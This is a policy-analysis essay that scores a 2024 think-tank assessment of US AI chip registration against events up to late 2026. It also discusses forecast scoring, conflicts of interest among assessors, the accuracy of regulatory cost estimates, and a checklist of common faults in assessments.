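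## Checking an assessment against what happened

Convergence Analysis published its assessment of chip registration on 12 April 2024, almost 32 months before negotiators in Congress released a defence bill that would make companies track their chips. That is long enough to check several of the assessment's findings against events.

### The 2024 assessment of chip registration

Convergence Analysis asked how likely the US government was to pass a policy of registering high-end AI chips, whether the policy would improve the enforcement of export controls and help reduce risks from AI models, and how it would affect innovation and competitiveness.

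To answer them, the think tank first described the existing export controls and the main chips and manufacturers. It then considered three possible requirements: registering each chip when it is made, reporting each change of owner, and building security features into the hardware. It judged how likely each one was partly by looking for precedents, such as the US rules on arms exports.

Finally, Convergence Analysis put together an example law to assess. It would tell BIS to register chips and collect reports on transfers, and would give BIS more money. It might also widen the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets the United States control some foreign goods made with American technology. A law was an odd choice, because Convergence Analysis thought an executive order was more likely and did not expect Congress to act soon. The summary contains no probabilities, no estimate of how many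 chips smugglers were moving, and no date for "the near future".

The verdicts below compare its main findings with events up to 9 December 2026.

| Finding in April 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The executive branch is likely to want chip registration, which is one of the next most likely ways to enforce export controls | Wrong about the next step; "interest" is too vague to score |
| Congress is unlikely to pass it soon | Right at first, then overtaken |
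| Registering chips at manufacture needs the compliance of only two or three American companies | Right |
| BIS is severely underfunded and may be unable to enforce the policy | Right |
| On-chip security features are hard to implement | Overtaken for location checks |
| Such features can probably be bypassed | Untested |
| Reporting transfers worldwide would bring strong objections from US allies | Untested |
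| A globally enforced policy would immediately improve enforcement and probably reduce smuggling | Untested |
| The policy would do little harm to innovation or Western competitiveness | Untested |
| It may increase concern about American overreach | Right about the concern, though tracking proposals caused it |

### The findings that held up

The finding on BIS has held up best. In June 2025 researchers were still urging Congress to approve the administration's request for more BIS funding, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS needs new AI chip notification requirement, whistleblower program, researchers say* (2025). They argued that the funding could pay for itself through fines. The 2026 drafts of the Chip Security Act still provided no additional funding for BIS.

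BIS also lacks information that more funding alone would not provide. Under its 2026 policy on selling H200 chips to China, exporters must certify that the sales will not divert chip-factory capacity from American customers. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* points out that BIS can't check this without seeing the factories' order books.

The finding about two or three companies was also right, but it covers only the easy part of the problem. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market in 2024, so a regulator could have registered almost every new chip by dealing with two firms. Smuggling happens after the chips have passed to server makers, resellers and cloud companies. In a case that US prosecutors made public in March 2026, the defendants allegedly removed the labels from real servers with hair dryers and stuck them on dummies to fool auditors. A register compiled at the factory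 would have contained the right serial numbers but would not have shown that the chips were gone.

### The findings that events contradicted or overtook

The executive branch did not go on to issue a general registration rule. In June 2025, the researchers who wanted more money for BIS were also asking it to create a chip notification requirement. According to Fudan University, BIS withdrew an AI chip export rule in 2026 that it had reportedly been considering. By then the government was also considering licences for H200 sales to China. Convergence Analysis had based its forecast on the Biden administration's record of tightening controls, but that administration had nine months left when it made the forecast. It warned that the 2024 elections could drastically change both the executive branch and Congress, but its headline finding on the executive branch doesn't reflect that warning.

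The forecast about Congress held for the rest of 2024. The first version of the Chip Security Act appeared 13 months after the assessment, and a House committee approved a later version, with location signals among its permitted mechanisms, 23 months after the assessment. Whether the forecast has failed depends on how it is read, because the act is not yet law and would require checks on where chips are, not a register of who owns them. Gridlock, the reason Convergence Analysis gave, proved a poor guide because the act's supporters got around it by attaching the act to the annual defence bill. Faisal notes that Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, a record that was already public in April 2024.

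Luck also played a part. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the chip measures gained momentum after revelations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information with her. Nobody could have predicted these revelations in 2024, but an assessor could have listed "a smuggling scandal" among the events that would make a law more likely.

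Convergence Analysis's finding on hardware was too broad. It treated on-chip security features as a single category and judged them difficult to implement. That is still a fair description of on-chip meters and off-switches. But location checks turned out to need mainly software, because the H100, already on sale in 2024, contained the secure hardware they rely on. Nvidia now runs location software on more than 100,000 chips. Listing the functions separately would probably have shown this difference. Convergence Analysis predicted only that the executive branch would not require such features at the time, and that prediction was correct.

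No published test shows whether smugglers could get past the checks. CSIS notes that the draft it examined did not specify what would happen if buyers faked the signals, or how officials would verify a location if someone had compromised the secure part of the chip.

### The findings that nobody can score yet

The two most important findings, on effectiveness and side effects, remain untested because no country has tried the policy. Smuggling continued on a large scale after 2024, but there was no register then, so this shows only that there was smuggling for a register to reduce.

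Even so, a careful reader could have found a problem with the effectiveness finding on the day it appeared. Convergence Analysis predicted that a "globally enforced" policy would probably reduce smuggling immediately. It also warned that BIS might be unable to enforce the policy without more money, and it did not expect Congress to pass a registration law providing that money soon. The favourable finding therefore assumed that the main obstacle identified in the assessment had been overcome. If there was, say, a 20% chance that BIS would get the resources, and registration would cut smuggling by 30% with them and 5% without them, the expected cut would be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

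The finding also needed to account for people trying to evade the register. If smugglers bought registered chips through a shell company that then vanished, as shell companies usually do, the register would still list that company as the owner. Officials would learn of the sale only if they visited, which again depends on having enough staff.

On side effects, Convergence Analysis reasoned that registration would not by itself reduce innovation because it restricts nothing. This leaves out the cost of compliance and the risk that someone steals the register. Convergence Analysis also predicted the argument about American overreach, but its prediction was about allies. Beijing's public objection to the three chip measures in July 2026, which Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026), is poor evidence for that prediction because the measures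 target China.

### Forecasts that someone can score

These findings are hard to score, in large part because they use words like "likely" and "near future". Suppose that in April 2024 one assessor had given a 5% chance, and another a 30% chance, that Congress would require companies to register or track AI chips by the end of 2026. A common measure of forecast accuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

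| Forecast | Score if the law passes in time | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | (0.05 − 1)² ≈ 0.90 | 0.05² ≈ 0.00 |
| 30% | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 | 0.30² = 0.09 |

A single score proves little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but an organisation's average over 50 forecasts would show whether it tends to be overconfident. The wording of the question matters as much as the probability. If the question had said "register" alone, a law that only required location checks would not have counted.

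### Assessors with a stake

Convergence Analysis said openly that it wanted to help such policies pass, but not all of its findings served that aim. It was pessimistic about Congress, blunt about BIS, and predicted trouble with allies. Nobody has been able to check the two findings that best suit its mission, which are that registration would quickly reduce smuggling and that it would do little harm. That is a reason to discount those two findings more than the others, though it doesn't prove bias.

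The same test applies to companies. In June 2026 three American firms, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which relays an NBC report. They predicted that reliable verification would increase chip sales and speed up export approvals, and acknowledged that they would benefit because they develop location-tracking technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, feared that the bill would hurt exports. Each side's forecast of chip sales matched its interests. Chip companies know their customers better than the tracking firms do, but neither forecast is much use without figures.

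A stated reason gives the reader something to check. When Huang denied in May 2025 that anyone was diverting AI chips, he pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tonnes (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). That weight would stop someone from carrying a system by hand, but freight companies move heavier things every day, so a reader could have rejected the argument without inside knowledge. In December 2026 Huang told senators that the supply chain was "complicated and vast" and had "sources of leakages".

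Consultants paid by the California Chamber of Commerce to review the state's privacy rules found an error in the agency's arithmetic, so industry funding is not a reason to ignore an assessment. But all their main criticisms made the rules look worse. A critic with a paying client has little reason to report errors that favour the client, so the reader needs someone else to look for those.

Disclosing donors helps readers see where bias in an assessment might come from. CNAS (2024), for example, states that it does not advocate on behalf of outside interests and names all its donors on its website every year. But readers can't tell from a list of donors whether bias changed a conclusion. Disclosure is more useful if the assessor also publishes the calculation, so that someone with the opposite interest can redo it with other assumptions.

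### Whether official cost forecasts prove accurate

Nobody seems to have systematically compared cost forecasts for AI rules with their actual costs, because there are too few rules and most are too new. The best evidence comes from environmental and workplace safety rules. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared official forecasts for 28 rules with later studies of those rules in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

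The working version, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), covers 25 rules and gives more detail. The researchers asked more than 50 experts for rules that had both an agency forecast and a fairly detailed later study. Most of the rules came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The researchers counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within its stated margin of error or within 25% of its single best estimate.

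| What the agency forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

EPA and OSHA were fairly good at predicting the cost per unit. EPA's figure was too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four. Their forecasts of total cost tended to be too high, largely because the rules had less effect than the agencies expected. For example, industry spent far less than predicted on OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many firms did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues wrote that in such cases society also gets less benefit.

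Wrong baselines caused errors too. Forecasts for the 1990 sulphur dioxide rules missed about two million tons of reductions that railway deregulation and other changes would have produced without the rules. Agencies also failed to foresee inventions. In 1986 nobody had a commercial way to make the chemical that replaced ozone-destroying CFCs in most new American car air conditioners from 1991. Agencies missed much simpler adjustments as well. Officials once expected a limit on a pesticide residue to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers adapted and had to destroy only three.

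Industry's forecasts could be further off than EPA's. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits to emit a ton later traded at about $150. An older study that Harrington and colleagues cite found that EPA's forecasts of capital spending ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger.

Later reviews reach similar but weaker conclusions. *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation* made 34 comparisons across nine case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. The most common causes of error were again wrong baselines and too little allowance for innovation. An earlier version, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective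 Cost Analyses*, reported that only a few of the studies provided information about a rule's total cost.

These researchers also had a stake in the results. EPA paid for part of the 1999 study, and one of its authors was on leave from a senior post there. Kopits, Wolverton and Fraas disclose that the first two work for the agency. EPA gains if people believe its rules turn out cheaper than forecast. It has no such reason to publicize that its rules may also achieve less than forecast, so that part of the 1999 study is more credible. The choice of rules is a bigger worry, because researchers could include only rules that somebody had gone back to study. Eight of the 25 rules used market incentives such as tradable permits, a rare approach that economists like to study. Agencies had overestimated the costs of seven of those eight.

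This evidence doesn't justify halving every official cost estimate for an AI rule, because low compliance can reduce benefits as well as costs. Suppose an agency forecasts that a rule will cost $10 million and bring $30 million of benefits, a net gain of $20 million. If only half the firms comply, and they are typical, the rule costs $5 million and brings $15 million of benefits, so the net gain falls to $10 million. A supporter who halved only the cost would claim a net gain of $25 million. New York's law on hiring software has probably cost employers very little, in many cases because they did nothing to comply.

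Fraas and colleagues recommend that when agencies adopt a rule, they decide how to measure its results. Before a chip-tracking requirement takes effect, Commerce could record how many chips exporters ship to each country, how many diversions BIS finds per inspection, and what exporters already spend on compliance. Without those figures, a researcher in 2030 would have to reconstruct the baseline from memory and press reports.

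### A checklist of visible faults

A reader can spot six common faults in an assessment without expert knowledge.

1. It has no baseline. The assessor compares the proposal with today, or with nothing at all. Look for a description of what would happen without the proposal, preferably with a number. "Tracking will reduce smuggling" means little without an estimate of how much smuggling there would otherwise be.
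2. It names no adversary. The assessor calls a mechanism "secure" or "bypassable" without specifying who would attack it, with how much money and on how many chips. A check that stops a trader may not stop a state.
3. It considers only one scenario. Every conclusion depends on the same government, the same technology and the same draft of the bill. The 2024 assessment mentioned the coming election but did not work out what each result would mean for chip registration.
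4. It counts costs without benefits, or benefits without costs. Check also that both figures assume the same level of compliance. An estimate that combines the costs of full compliance with the benefits of partial compliance will make any rule look bad.
5. Its political forecasts have no date. "Unlikely in the near future" can't be wrong until somebody decides when the near future ends. Ask for a probability, a deadline and a definition of what would count.
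6. It doesn't state what would change the conclusion. An assessor who calls a technology unproven should be able to describe the test that would prove it, and one who calls it ready should be able to describe the failure that would show otherwise.
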